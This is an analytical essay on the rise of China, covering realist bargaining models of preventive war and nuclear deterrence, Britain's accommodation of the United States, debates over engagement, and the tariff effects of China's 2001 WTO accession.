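The dominant state would win a war today with probability 0.8. Since victory brings the prize in both periods, war today is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to the dominant state and 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20 to the rising state.

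Now suppose the dominant state waits, and growth raises the rival's chance of winning to 0.6. A war in the second period would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the rival, so the dominant state has to offer it 40 and keeps 60. The dominant state need not offer anything in the first period, because the rival expects 40 from waiting and only 20 from fighting immediately. Peace is therefore worth 100 + 60 = 160 to the dominant state, which is better than war.

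If growth raises the rival's chance of winning a war to 0.9, the rival can demand 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 in the second period. The dominant state keeps only 30, so peace is worth 130 to it and preventive war is worth 140. With these numbers, preventive war is better for the dominant state when the rival's later chance of winning is above 0.8.

This war makes both sides worse off than a deal would. The rival expects 20 from the war, so it would much rather promise to take only 55 in the second period, which would leave the dominant state with 145 in all and no reason to fight. But nothing would hold the rival to that promise once it was strong enough to demand 70. It also cannot compensate the dominant state in advance, because the dominant state already has all of the first prize.

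Mearsheimer's policy of restricting trade would be another option here. If the restrictions kept the rival's later chance of winning at 0.6 instead of 0.9, they would raise the value of peace from 130 to 160. A government that had ruled out preventive war should be willing to accept a loss of up to 30 from the restrictions, provided they worked and did not cause a war.

### What nuclear weapons change

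If the cost of war rises to 100 for each side, the rival's growth no longer matters. Even with a 0.9 chance of winning, the rival's expected payoff from war would be 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10. Its threat to fight is no longer believable, so the dominant state can offer nothing in either period, and peace is worth 200 to it. The rival gains nothing from being stronger, so it has no reason to pay for more forces. This is close to what Monteiro expects of states with secure nuclear arsenals.

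The result changes if war has an intermediate cost of 40 for each side. The rival can still demand 50 in the second period, but the dominant state would rather give way than fight now.

| Rival's later chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Value of war today to the dominant state | Value of peace to the dominant state | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 140 | 160 | Peace, and the rival gets 40 later |
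| 0.9 | 20 | 140 | 130 | Preventive war |
| 0.9 | 40 | 120 | 150 | Peace, and the rival gets 50 later |
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 200 | Peace, and the rival gets nothing |

When war costs 40, accommodation keeps the peace now but the dominant state loses ground later, as Mearsheimer and Layne would expect. When war costs 100, accommodation preserves the state's dominance. The two sides could therefore agree about China's growth and still disagree about its consequences, because they differ on how costly leaders expect a war to be.

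Hardly anyone thinks that one nuclear power could conquer another without unbearable losses, but Mearsheimer argues that a war in Asia could be more limited. In Cold War Europe, two huge armies equipped with thousands of nuclear weapons faced each other, and leaders on both sides understood the danger. A fight over Taiwan or the islands of the South China Sea would take place mainly on open water, between ships and aircraft. He thinks leaders might expect to keep such a war limited, although he warns that the losing side might consider using nuclear weapons. In *The Persistence of Great Power Politics*, David Edelstein, a political scientist at Georgetown University, similarly expects nuclear weapons to keep a major war unlikely but sees a significant risk of crises and skirmishes that could escalate.

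To add escalation to the example, suppose that a limited war costs each side 20 and a nuclear exchange would cost each a further 2,000. If leaders put the chance of escalation at 1 percent, the expected cost of war is 40, and the rival can still demand half of the second prize. If they put it at 3.5 percent, the expected cost is 90, and the rival no longer gains anything by fighting. These figures are invented, but a difference this small could easily decide the dispute about nuclear weapons, and nobody knows the true probability.

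The example also favours the dominant state by letting it make the offers. If war cost 100 and the rival made the offer in the second period, the dominant state would accept getting nothing rather than fight, and the rival would take the whole prize. When war is very costly, the advantage lies with whichever side can take or hold something and leave the other to start the fighting. Monteiro's conclusion is therefore more reliable where the dominant state already holds what is in dispute than in places such as the South China Sea, where a rival can advance in steps too small to be worth a war. Edelstein describes China as slowly expanding its presence throughout Asia and meeting little resistance.

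### Why leaders put the problem off

If governments followed the logic of preventive war, they would often attack rivals before those rivals grew strong. Gilpin thought that leaders who believed they had to choose between decline and war had usually fought. In *Over the Horizon*, Edelstein (2017) found that declining and rising powers cooperate more often than this suggests. His cases include Germany in the late nineteenth century and between the world wars, the United States around 1900, and the Soviet Union after 1945.

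He attributes the cooperation to leaders' time horizons. Leaders must weigh a distant threat against urgent problems, and cooperating with the rising state often brings immediate benefits. In the bargaining example, when the rival's later chance of winning is 0.9 and war costs 20, preventive war is the better choice only if leaders value the second period at more than 80 percent of the first. If they value it half as much as the first, peace is worth 115 to them and war only 100.

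Uncertainty also encourages governments to wait. They cannot know whether a fast-growing country will keep growing or what it will want when it is strong. If leaders think the rival's later chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, peace is worth 145 on average, and they will wait. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate* describes how a rising power can exploit this uncertainty by hiding its capabilities, which keeps the established power focused on short-term gains. Once the rising power becomes assertive, the established one starts thinking about the long term.

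Edelstein (2017) gives Britain and Germany in the 1920s as an example. Britain had to decide whether to restrain Germany at once or wait, and Germany had to decide whether to press its claims at once or delay. Britain was too concerned with its immediate economic problems to deal with a possible long-term threat, and the two countries cooperated more than expected.

Edelstein applied the same idea to China in a 2018 piece for Good Authority. After the 2001 attacks, the United States focused on terrorism and its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Trade with China helped the American economy and let Washington concentrate on those wars, while China gained the wealth to strengthen its military. He doubted that the United States could still do much to restrain China's growth.

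Edelstein's account helps with a difficulty in Mearsheimer's theory. If great powers have little choice but to compete, it is odd that four American administrations helped a future rival to grow. Mearsheimer blames a mistaken faith in democracy and open markets. He may be right, but he then has to concede that ideas can override the pressures of the international system for nearly thirty years. In Edelstein's account, short horizons and real uncertainty would have been enough to produce the policy, even if American leaders were not deluded.

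In a review for the Modern War Institute, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, the political scientist Albert Wolf complained that Edelstein never says how to measure a leader's time horizon. This is a serious gap because, without an independent measure, researchers may be tempted to infer short horizons from the cooperation that those horizons are supposed to explain.

### How Britain gave way to the United States

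The most encouraging precedent for accommodation is Britain's treatment of the United States before the First World War. Toje reports that the political scientist Graham Allison studied sixteen cases since the fifteenth century in which a rising power challenged an established one. Allison found that three-quarters of them ended in war, but Britain and the United States avoided it.

In Gilpin's account, Britain by the 1890s faced rivals on every continent and sea while its economy was slowing. Some reformers wanted to pool the empire's resources, and others wanted to modernise British industry. Neither plan made much progress, so Britain cut its commitments instead. That decade it settled the border dispute between Venezuela and its colony British Guiana as the United States wanted. It made an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settled its quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.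 By 1914 it could concentrate its forces against Germany.

Britain did much more than allow American economic growth. It gave way on a border and in effect accepted American primacy in the Caribbean, which was closer to disengagement than to the defensive accommodation that Monteiro recommends. We cannot learn from this case what would have happened if Britain had welcomed American growth but refused to yield the region. The case also predates nuclear weapons, and Monteiro does not expect dominance to last without them.

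These concessions ended a century of uneasy relations between Britain and the United States and laid the foundation for the alliance that won both world wars. The United States still eventually replaced Britain as the leading power, but this does not show that the concessions caused Britain's decline. Britain's industrial growth had already slowed, and Germany was challenging it too. Gilpin mentions critics who thought Britain had conceded too little. They argued that it should have left India and everything east of Suez, because holding on drained resources it later needed against Hitler.

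A low share of spending on arms is poor evidence that a rising state is content. Beckley points out in the roundtable that the United States pushed the other great powers out of the Western Hemisphere while spending about 1 percent of its output on defence. A rising state can take over its region with little military spending if the established powers have more pressing worries elsewhere.

Scholars disagree about why Britain and the United States stayed at peace. In Cato Unbound's *How International Hegemony Changes Hands* (2018), Kori Schake mainly credits a growing sense of similarity, as Britain became more democratic and the United States became an empire. When they clashed over Venezuela in 1895, many Britons thought of a war with Americans as a war within the family, which limited what their government could do. Schake sees no such feeling between the United States and China.

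Similarity can't be the whole explanation. Layne notes in his 2018 chapter that Britain and Germany also had cultural, religious and dynastic ties and traded heavily with each other. They had no concrete territorial quarrel, yet they went to war in 1914. Geography and timing made a large difference. Germany was building a battle fleet just across the North Sea, whereas Gilpin describes the American challenge as limited and long-term. Britain was willing to concede the Caribbean partly because doing so helped it face a more immediate danger.

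The United States made a comparable choice in the Cold War, when it improved relations with China to contain the Soviet Union. It is much harder to name a greater threat that would justify giving way to China today. Schake argues that China's neighbours prefer the present order and remain American allies by choice, so an American withdrawal would abandon countries that want the United States to stay.

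Schake's comparison does support the case for accommodation in one respect. She thinks the rising United States behaved much as China does now, breaking rules when it could and bullying smaller neighbours. If so, bad behaviour by a rising power does not make war inevitable.

### Whether the growth could have been stopped

Gilpin's theory gives little reason to assume that another policy would have preserved American dominance, as critics do when they blame accommodation for its loss. If skills spread through contact between societies, a dominant state can slow that spread by restricting trade and technology, but it has to keep the restrictions in place while other advanced countries are free to sell. Layne expects coalitions formed to maintain such restrictions to weaken.

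Mearsheimer's own figures show how much containment would have had to achieve. He cites a projection that China will have 3.7 times as many people as the United States by 2050. If its output per person is half of America's by then, China will be about 1.8 times as wealthy. To keep China's total economy smaller, the United States would have to hold Chinese output per person below about 27 percent of its own. Mearsheimer estimates that in 2021 China had four times America's population and 70 percent of its wealth, which puts Chinese output per person at about 17 percent of America's.

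His policy could still help, because a rival that becomes rich in 2060 is less of a problem for the present generation than one that becomes rich in 2020, and the dominant state might use the extra time to increase its lead. But a policy that only delays the rival's rise also ends in a loss of dominance, unless something else changes. Realist theory cannot show how much delay the United States could have achieved in the 1990s, because that depends on trade and technology.

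China's growth might also stop without any American effort to contain it. Wolf faulted Edelstein for assuming that China would keep rising, when it might get stuck at middle income as other countries have. In that case, accommodation would have done the United States little harm, while containment would have meant giving up trade and inviting hostility to prevent a rise that was not going to continue.

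### Whether dominance is worth the price

Even if containment would have worked, it would have been the right policy only if dominance was worth what it took to keep. American planners seem to have thought it was, even though their government was helping China grow. A draft Pentagon document from the early 1990s, which Layne quotes in the roundtable, said the United States should deter potential competitors "from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role".

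Layne expects accommodation to end in rivalry, but he has long argued that the United States should stop trying to preserve a unipolar world. He thinks a state with no equal is easily tempted into military adventures and fights in places of little value to prove that its promises are credible. He lists Panama, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo among the American interventions since the end of the Cold War. Someone who agrees with him can support accommodation while accepting that it ends American dominance.

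The value of dominance also depends on who comes next. Schake argues that leading states remake the international order to reflect their own politics. Britain gave way to the United States, another democracy with similar ideas about trade and government. She expects that an order led by China would rest on privileges rather than rights and on power rather than law. Edelstein thinks such an order is much harder to predict. China has benefited from open trade and dislikes the promotion of democracy, so it might keep some parts of the present order and discard others.

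Mearsheimer wants to preserve something narrower than dominance in Monteiro's sense. He wants the United States to remain supreme in its own hemisphere and to stop any other great power from dominating Asia or Europe. If the United States could no longer fight long wars on every continent, but could still help Asian countries keep China in check, it would have lost its dominance as Monteiro defines it. It would still have most of what Mearsheimer thinks it needs to be safe.

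## The view that trade draws the rising state into the existing order

Many of the officials who brought China into the World Trade Organization relied on trade to change what China wants. Monteiro and his realist critics disagree about whether a richer China will arm against the United States, but none of them relies on trade to have this effect.

Supporters of engagement made three claims that people often treat as one, though any could be true without the others: that trade would liberalise China's politics, that it would give China a stake in international rules, and that it would make war too expensive. The journalist James Mann doubted in *The China Fantasy* (2007) that trade would bring democracy. Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) quotes him asking what would happen if China became "fully integrated into the world's economy" yet remained "entirely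 undemocratic".

### Whether trade would liberalise China's politics

In his March 2000 *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Bill Clinton described how trade might weaken the Chinese Communist Party's control over people's lives. Much of the Party's power came from state-owned companies, which had provided workers with housing, schools, clinics and food shops. Clinton expected foreign competition to shrink these companies. As workers moved to private firms, the government would have fewer ways to control them, and people with more independence would "demand a greater say". He also expected cheaper communications equipment to spread the internet, which he thought Beijing would find very hard to control.

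Clinton's example was the industrial city of Shenyang, where old state factories were closing. The city could not afford the bonuses that Beijing had promised for the fiftieth anniversary of communist rule, and residents protested. To calm them, officials let some residents vote in local elections, although the party still chose the candidates. Clinton thought that officials who made such concessions would find them hard to take back.

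Clinton was more confident that trade would loosen the state's control over daily life than that the government would reform. He said that WTO membership did not guarantee political reform and that change would also require outside pressure on human rights. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had admitted that nobody knew what China would be like in twenty years.

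By 2018 many Americans thought the policy had failed. In *The China Reckoning*, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who later helped run China policy under President Biden, wrote that supporters of engagement "foresaw inevitable and increasing openness in China". They argued that trade and diplomacy had produced neither political nor economic openness.

Johnston (2019) replied in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* that officials had promised much less. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that progress on human rights would be gradual at best and "by no means inevitable". Robert Kapp, who lobbied for permanent normal trade relations on behalf of American business, told the Senate that they would not bring multi-party democracy to Beijing. Chas Freeman, a diplomat who had worked on China since the Nixon years, recalled that policy was aimed almost entirely at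 China's behaviour abroad.

Johnston is right that most officials hedged, but he is too generous to Clinton. In early 1997 Clinton compared the spread of liberty in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston reads this as a forecast of growing pressure on the regime, which is a very modest reading given that the fall of the Wall helped end a communist state. Other officials also predicted political change. Condoleezza Rice, who advised George W. Bush in the 2000 campaign, wrote that trade could open China's economy and "ultimately, its politics too", as Dong Jung Kim notes in *A Twenty Years’ Crisis?*.

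Even if political change in China was never the main aim of engagement, the prospect of it helped presidents defend the policy. *What Happened to "Engagement" with China?* (Davis, 2025) reports that the United States formally adopted engagement only after Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Congress seemed ready to blacklist Beijing, and the government needed a reason to keep working with China. When critics objected that trade rewarded repression, the government could reply that it hoped trade would bring freedom.

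The forecast about China's government has failed so far. Johnston himself finds essentially no improvement in political and civil rights during the years of engagement, and considerable regression under Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012. Xi's government interned Uyghurs on a mass scale. Chinese society changed more. Johnston reports that young, educated city dwellers and people with foreign ties tend to be more liberal and less nationalistic, although people who were already liberal may also have been more likely to seek those ties. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2024) recalls that many experts thought Chinese citizens had more personal freedom than ever before.

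Some defenders say political reform may still come. *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, in The National Interest, is subtitled "It just hasn't succeeded yet." Without a deadline, no evidence could disprove this claim.

### Whether China gained a stake in the rules

Clinton said that membership of the World Trade Organization would, for the first time, subject some of China's most important decisions to international review and binding dispute settlement. Opponents answered that China would break its promises. Clinton pointed out that other members had been accused of the same thing, and argued that common rules were still better than none.

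By 2005 China had joined most of the main international institutions. Robert Zoellick, Bush's deputy secretary of state, thought membership was no longer enough. *Whither China* (Zoellick, 2005) urged the country to become a "responsible stakeholder". Every country uses diplomacy to pursue its own interests, he said, but a stakeholder also recognises that the international system sustains its prosperity, and so works to sustain that system.

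Zoellick's examples were mostly complaints. He wanted China to stop intellectual property theft, give up trying to "lock up" energy supplies, help restrain the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran, and take some responsibility for the crisis in Sudan, where it bought oil. He also warned that other countries would hedge against China's growing power. He thought that integration had succeeded, but he did not believe that trade would make China a stakeholder without further persuasion.

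In *The Rise of China and the Future of the West*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2008) argued that a rising state had reason to sustain rules that others had written, because the American-led order was "hard to overturn and easy to join". Its markets were open to newcomers, so a country could grow rich within it. Trade rules would protect China from the discrimination that rising exporters often face, and it could gain votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank as its economy grew. A challenger would have to overcome a coalition of rich democracies, and nuclear weapons had made great-power war, the usual way of overturning an order, too dangerous.

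Ikenberry's most striking precedent is Japan. Its economy grew from 5 percent of the size of America's in the late 1940s to more than 60 percent by the early 1990s, yet Japan never challenged the existing order. But Ikenberry counts Japan's alliance with the United States among the ties that bound it to the West. China has no such alliance, so Japan's example doesn't show that trade and institutions would be enough to keep China from challenging the order.

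*Rising Powers and Revisionism in Emerging International Orders* (Schweller, 2015) gave another reason to expect restraint. Rising states are by definition doing better than others under the existing rules, so they have a lot to lose by overturning them. Psychologists have found that people tend to avoid risks when winning and accept them when losing. Schweller also argued that a state making steady gains will put off demands for higher status until its growth slows. He concluded that "a rising China is a satisfied China".

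Layne expects the opposite, because he thinks wealth raises a state's ambitions. China's greater assertiveness since about 2010 is consistent with both his view and Schweller's. China was much richer by then, which fits Layne's view, but its growth was also about to slow, which fits Schweller's.

Johnston found that China followed some international rules more closely than others. He argues that there is no single liberal order for China to accept or reject.

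| Area | China's support, as Johnston judged it in 2019 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty and the United Nations | Strong | China wanted to bring more matters, such as internet governance, under the UN |
| Trade | Moderate | Tariffs were much lower than in the 1990s, but technology theft and opaque regulation continued |
| Law of the sea | Weak | China claimed historical rights in the South China Sea that did not comply with the UN convention |
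| Political rights | Opposed | China invoked sovereignty to reject outside pressure for liberalisation |

In 1997 Clinton named six areas in which engagement would draw China into common arrangements: security partnerships, trade, arms control, action against terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston judged that China had moved closer to international norms in all but human rights. This test is fair to what Clinton promised, but it is lenient because it measures improvement from a low starting point and leaves out the law of the sea. China's record on trade was also becoming uneven. Between 2014 and 2018, it lowered its barriers to trade in services in eight of twenty-two sectors and raised them in ten, although most of the increases were small.

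In January 2018 the US Trade Representative said that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO" (Cato Unbound, *Perhaps No One Lost China*, 2018). Nye described broad agreement by 2024 that China should have faced more punishment for breaking WTO rules.

According to *After Engagement* (deLisle and Goldstein, 2021), China first joined international institutions without challenging the status quo, but under Xi it grew more assertive in trying to influence them. Such ambition does not necessarily mean that integration failed, since Ikenberry's argument depends on new members gaining a larger role.

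The established powers were slow to give China that role, and China found it much easier to enter the order's markets than to share in running its institutions. Schweller noted in 2015 that China had the world's second-largest economy but less than 4 percent of the votes in the IMF, fewer than Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg combined. Washington was still holding up a 2010 agreement to redistribute the votes. By then, China, Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa had agreed to create their own development bank.

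Of the three claims, this one has the most evidence, but the evidence mainly concerns rules that helped China grow or protected its government from interference. China had reason to support those rules anyway. Its record is much worse where the rules would have required it to give up something it valued, as in the South China Sea.

### Whether trade would make war too expensive

Trade might prevent war even if China's government never liberalised and cared nothing for international rules. Kim describes two ways scholars think this could work: war would destroy profitable trade, and companies that depended on that trade would press their government to avoid war.

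American officials were less direct than scholars in arguing that trade discourages war. Clinton told supporters of "peace and security for Asia" to back the trade agreement because, he said, rejecting it would strengthen hardliners in China, including those willing to use force against Taiwan. Zoellick came closer to the argument when he said that China needed a peaceful environment to develop. Ikenberry credited nuclear weapons, not trade, with making great-power war unlikely. The argument still has supporters in China. An opinion article in the state magazine Beijing Review (2026) argued that economic ties continue to discourage war, even though China and the United States are separating their economies in sensitive sectors.

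Trade could remove the motive for preventive war in the earlier bargaining example. When the rival's chance of winning rose to 0.9, it could demand 70 of the second prize, and the dominant state valued preventive war at 140 and peace at only 130. Suppose the rival would also lose trade worth 20 in a later war. It could then demand only 50, which would raise the value of peace to 150, and the dominant state would no longer want to fight. In this example, any trade loss above 10 is enough to prevent the war.

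However, the same trade may have made the rival strong. If its chance of winning had stayed at 0.6, peace would have been worth 160 to the dominant state even without the trade. Accommodation then prevents a war but leaves the dominant state with 10 less, unless its own profits from trade make up the difference. The rival also has less to lose by fighting if it expects other countries to keep buying its goods during a war, or expects to lose its markets soon anyway.

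China and the United States have not fought since they began trading on a large scale, but both have nuclear weapons, so their peace is weak evidence that trade prevents war. Heavy trade did not keep Britain and Germany from going to war in 1914. Trade probably gives states more to lose from war, but nobody has shown that this is enough to determine whether they fight.

### Why losing first place might matter less

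Ikenberry accepted that American dominance would end. He thought the United States should ask what kind of international order it would want to live under once it was less powerful. He borrowed the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should design institutions as if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor.

If the rules would still protect American trade and security after China became stronger, losing first place would harm the United States much less than the realists suppose. A government that believed this would worry less about slowing its rival. It would use its remaining influence to strengthen international institutions and give rising states a reason to join them. Ikenberry wanted Washington to do this while it could still shape the order that a stronger China would face.

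But countries must be willing to enforce the rules, and for this Ikenberry relied on the combined strength of the rich democracies. He argued that China might overtake the United States but would have a much harder time overtaking the whole Western coalition. His argument therefore still depends on the balance of power, with the coalition in place of a single dominant state. It would fail if the allies divided or if the United States abandoned the rules, and even in 2008 he complained that many American officials were openly hostile to them. In his 2018 essay *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, he still expected openness and common rules to outlast American leadership.

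The argument is weaker on security than on trade. A trade tribunal can rule against an unfair tariff, but it can't defend Taiwan. Rules that outlast a state's military primacy would also do little to reassure a government that values primacy for its own sake.

### Whether engagement undermined itself

The China scholar David Shambaugh reassessed the policy in a 2025 book, which he presented in the Hoover Institution's *Breaking the Engagement* (2025). He thinks American governments wanted to modernise China, liberalise its politics and society, bring it into the international order, and exchange people with it. Unlike Johnston, he treats political liberalisation as a core aim, though he distinguishes it from democratisation. He calls the effort to integrate China "partially successful".

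His most surprising finding is that suspicion and friction grew as the two societies became more involved with each other. From about 2010, American companies, universities, journalists and charities met more obstacles in China, and conditions worsened under Xi. Many of these groups had defended engagement in Washington, and China was now alienating them.

Shambaugh traces much of China's suspicion to American hopes of changing it politically. Chinese leaders had believed since the 1950s that Americans wanted to transform China's system peacefully, and he thinks they were right. Clinton had publicly recommended the trade agreement partly because it would weaken the Chinese government's control over its citizens. Leaders who took him at his word had reason to restrict foreign contact even while they welcomed foreign trade. The attempt to liberalise China may therefore have made it harder to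 integrate into the existing order.

Shambaugh blames Xi for the breakdown of engagement, but the party's fears were much older than Xi. According to Shambaugh, earlier leaders had set those fears aside because they gained so much from the relationship. A realist would say that China needed those gains less once it was rich. Xi came to power as China was becoming much stronger, so the timing alone cannot show whether his leadership or China's growing strength mattered more. The Cipher Brief quotes Shambaugh as saying that engagement "has failed miserably", which is harsher than his judgement of its separate aims supports.

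Whether engagement was a mistake also depends on what would have happened without it. Johnston thinks the United States might have faced a hostile, militarised China, shut out of world markets and readier to help North Korea and Iran develop nuclear weapons. He says critics assume instead that the United States would have gained a two-decade head start in containing China.

Kim's account of the early 1990s makes both versions doubtful. In 1993 Clinton made renewing China's trade terms conditional on progress in human rights. According to a State Department official, none of China's main trading partners intended to join the United States in raising tariffs. That November the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, visited China and signed contracts worth $3 billion, and in May 1994 Clinton dropped the condition. If the United States had refused to engage, China would probably have kept trading with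 almost everyone else.

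## China's entry into the World Trade Organization and what it changed

China applied to join the world trade system in July 1986 and became a WTO member on 11 December 2001. In between, it had to negotiate with every member that asked for talks. As USTR's *Background Information on China's Accession to the World Trade Organization* explains, the best terms that any of them won then applied to all. (USTR is the office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates American trade agreements.)

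### The decisions of 1999 to 2001

The United States and China signed their bilateral agreement on 15 November 1999. China had completed similar agreements with 35 others by the end of 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Agreements* (2000).

Congress voted on whether to grant China permanent normal trade relations (PNTR), which would end the yearly decision about tariffs on Chinese goods, but not on whether China could join the WTO. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 24 May 2000 by 237 votes to 197. Republicans voted 164 to 57 in favour and Democrats 138 to 73 against, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Vote Results for Roll Call 228* (2000). Associated Press' *House Approves China Trade Bill* (2000) called the result a big win for Clinton and corporate America and a "bruising blow" to organised labour and human rights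 groups. The Senate passed the bill in September by 83 votes to 15, and it became law on 10 October.

The law applied only once China joined the WTO. China had not joined by June 2001, so President George W. Bush had to renew the old terms for another year (Dumbaugh 2001, *Voting on NTR for China Again in 2001, and Past Congressional Decisions*). WTO members approved China's entry in November, and its permanent trade status took effect on 1 January 2002.

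### What each side changed

American tariffs on Chinese goods hardly changed when China joined. The United States had charged China its ordinary rates since 1980, under waivers that the president had to renew each year. If a waiver had lapsed, Chinese goods would have faced the much higher rates that Congress set in the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. Handley and Limão calculate in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017) that the average tariff in 2000 was 4 percent and would have jumped to 31 percent.

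The threat that China would lose its ordinary US tariff rates was real, at least in the early 1990s. After the Tiananmen Square killings, the House voted every year on whether to revoke them. It voted to do so in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate did not agree. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, found that, on average, 38 percent of House votes between 1990 and 2001 were against renewal.

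China promised to change much more. These are some of its main commitments, as USTR listed them in 2001:

| Area | Before entry | What China promised |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs on the industrial goods that mattered most to American companies | 25 percent on average in 1997 | 7 percent |
| Tariffs on the farm goods that mattered most to American farmers | 31 percent on average in 1997 | 14 percent |
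| Tariffs on cars | 80 to 100 percent | 25 percent by July 2006 |
| Right to import and export | Restricted to certain companies and products | All companies within three years |
| Wholesale and retail trade | Mostly closed to foreign companies | Mostly open within three years |
| Foreign banks | Mostly limited to foreign-currency business in selected cities | Business in Chinese currency, with individuals as well as companies, within five years |

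China also agreed to stop subsidising exports and to stop making foreign investors transfer technology in return for approval. State-owned companies were to buy and sell for commercial reasons only, without government influence.

Some terms were harsher than the usual WTO rules. According to *World Trade Organization* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, other members could restrict surges of imports from China for twelve years. For fifteen years, they could also ignore China's domestic prices when judging whether it was selling goods abroad too cheaply.

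### How much the end of the tariff threat added to exports

Removing the threat of higher tariffs can increase trade even if tariffs stay the same. Suppose a Chinese company can spend $1 million on equipment to make goods for American shops. It will earn $250,000 a year at ordinary tariffs and nothing at the higher ones, so it needs four years at ordinary tariffs to recover its money. If tariffs have a 13 percent chance of jumping each year, the chance of four such years in a row is only 0.87⁴, or about 57 percent, so the company may well decide to wait.

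Handley and Limão estimate that before China joined, exporters saw a 13 percent risk each year of a large tariff increase. They got this figure by comparing thousands of products. Products facing larger potential increases should have gained more from the end of the threat. Between 2000 and 2005, Chinese exports to the United States did grow faster in those products, but only in industries where companies had to make a large investment before they could export, as the theory predicts.

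Handley and Limão estimate that ending the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by about 38 percent by 2005. China's share of American spending on manufactured goods roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, to 4.5 percent. They estimate that it would have been 3.3 percent without the change. By 2010 the share had tripled from its 2000 level, and they think it would otherwise have doubled.

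Even on their estimate, most of the growth had other causes. They mention China's internal reforms, many from the 1990s and some aimed at exports. In 2001, USTR also described China as having moved gradually toward a market economy for two decades. The accession agreement required further reforms, which probably helped Chinese exporters too. But China had promised those reforms to the whole WTO, so they did not depend on American tariff policy alone.

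The effect on China's total growth was smaller still. Pierce and Schott report that Chinese exports to the United States rose from $100 billion in 2000 to $323 billion in 2007. Handley and Limão's estimate for 2005 implies that these exports would have been 27 percent lower if the tariff threat had remained. If the same was true in 2007, China would have lost about $87 billion in sales that year, or 2.5 percent of its roughly $3.5 trillion economy. Spread over the years since 2001, that is roughly 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, at a time when China was growing at around 10 percent a year.

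This calculation is rough and could be too high or too low. Chinese factories assembled many of these exports from imported parts, so China kept only some of the money, and companies shut out of the American market could have sold more elsewhere. But exporting may also have taught Chinese companies skills that helped the rest of the economy. Pierce and Schott found that exports increased most among foreign-owned companies in China, which may have brought technology with them.

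### Whether 1980 mattered more than 2001

The main challenge to these estimates is *Trade-Policy Dynamics* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2021), which studies American imports from China back to the 1970s. The products whose tariffs fell most when the United States gave China ordinary tariff rates in 1980 were also the ones whose tariffs would rise most if China lost those rates. If imports of these products grew quickly after 2001, they might have been responding to the end of that threat or still responding to the 1980 tariff cuts.

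Alessandria and colleagues estimate that Chinese exports took as long as twenty years to complete 90 percent of their adjustment to a tariff change. Exporters adjust slowly because they have to find customers, build factories and learn what sells.

They also used a model of exporters' decisions to estimate how likely companies thought China was to lose its ordinary tariff rates. In 1981 the estimated risk for the coming year was 81 percent. It began to fall quickly in 1986, when China applied to join the trade system, and rose again temporarily after Tiananmen. By the late 1990s it was between 5 and 10 percent, and between 1999 and 2008 it fell by less than two percentage points. If these estimates are right, WTO entry did little to reassure exporters, because most of them already expected low tariffs to continue.

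Handley and Limão's evidence about industries with large upfront investments is inconclusive, because those investments make companies both wary of a tariff threat and slow to respond to a tariff cut. The longer period that Alessandria and colleagues study is an advantage, since data that start in the 1990s cannot show whether these products were already catching up.

However, Handley and Limão's estimate of the risk comes from a model, and some companies behaved as though the vote in 2000 mattered. A representative of the toy company Mattel told Congress that year that the risk of losing ordinary tariff rates might be small but the consequences would be "catastrophic", since toys would have faced a 70 percent tariff. Pierce and Schott cite a congressional commission that counted more than eighty companies announcing plans to move production to China between October 2000 and April 2001, with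 announcements rising from two a month to nineteen. Announcements are weaker evidence than trade figures, but they make it hard to believe the law had no effect. I would treat Handley and Limão's figure as closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

### If Congress had refused

If twenty House members had switched sides in May 2000, the vote would have been tied and the bill would have failed, but China could still have joined the WTO. The organisation usually decides by consensus, but GAO noted that a two-thirds majority could admit a new member. The Clinton administration planned to use a clause that lets two members decline to apply WTO rules to each other, rather than block China's entry. The United States had used this clause with Mongolia in 1997 while voting to admit it.

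Trade between the United States and China would then have continued under a 1979 agreement. The president could have kept renewing China's ordinary tariff rates each year, and China would still have owed American goods the lowest tariffs it gave anyone. But American companies would have had no general right to provide services in China or to import and export goods there, and Washington could not have brought cases against China at the WTO. European and Japanese companies would have had these advantages.

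Europe and Japan would almost certainly have kept trading with China. The European Union had given China the equivalent of permanent status in 1980, so European companies had never faced a yearly vote. China's other trading partners had also declined to join Clinton's tariff threat in 1993.

Refusing permanent status was therefore a very mild form of containment. Revoking China's ordinary tariff rates altogether, as Mearsheimer would have done, would have been much harsher. Handley and Limão estimate that a 1 percent rise in the tariff-inclusive cost of a product cuts Chinese exports of it by about 6.7 percent. By that estimate, raising the average tariff from 4 to 31 percent would have cut exports to the United States by nearly four-fifths in the long run. This calculation extrapolates from small tariff changes to a very large one, and it ignores goods that would have reached America through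 other countries.

| American policy | Average tariff on Chinese goods | Chinese exports to the United States, compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse permanent status but renew each year | About 4 percent, with a continuing threat | 27 percent lower by 2005 (Handley and Limão), or little different (Alessandria and colleagues) |
| Revoke ordinary rates | About 31 percent | Perhaps four-fifths lower |

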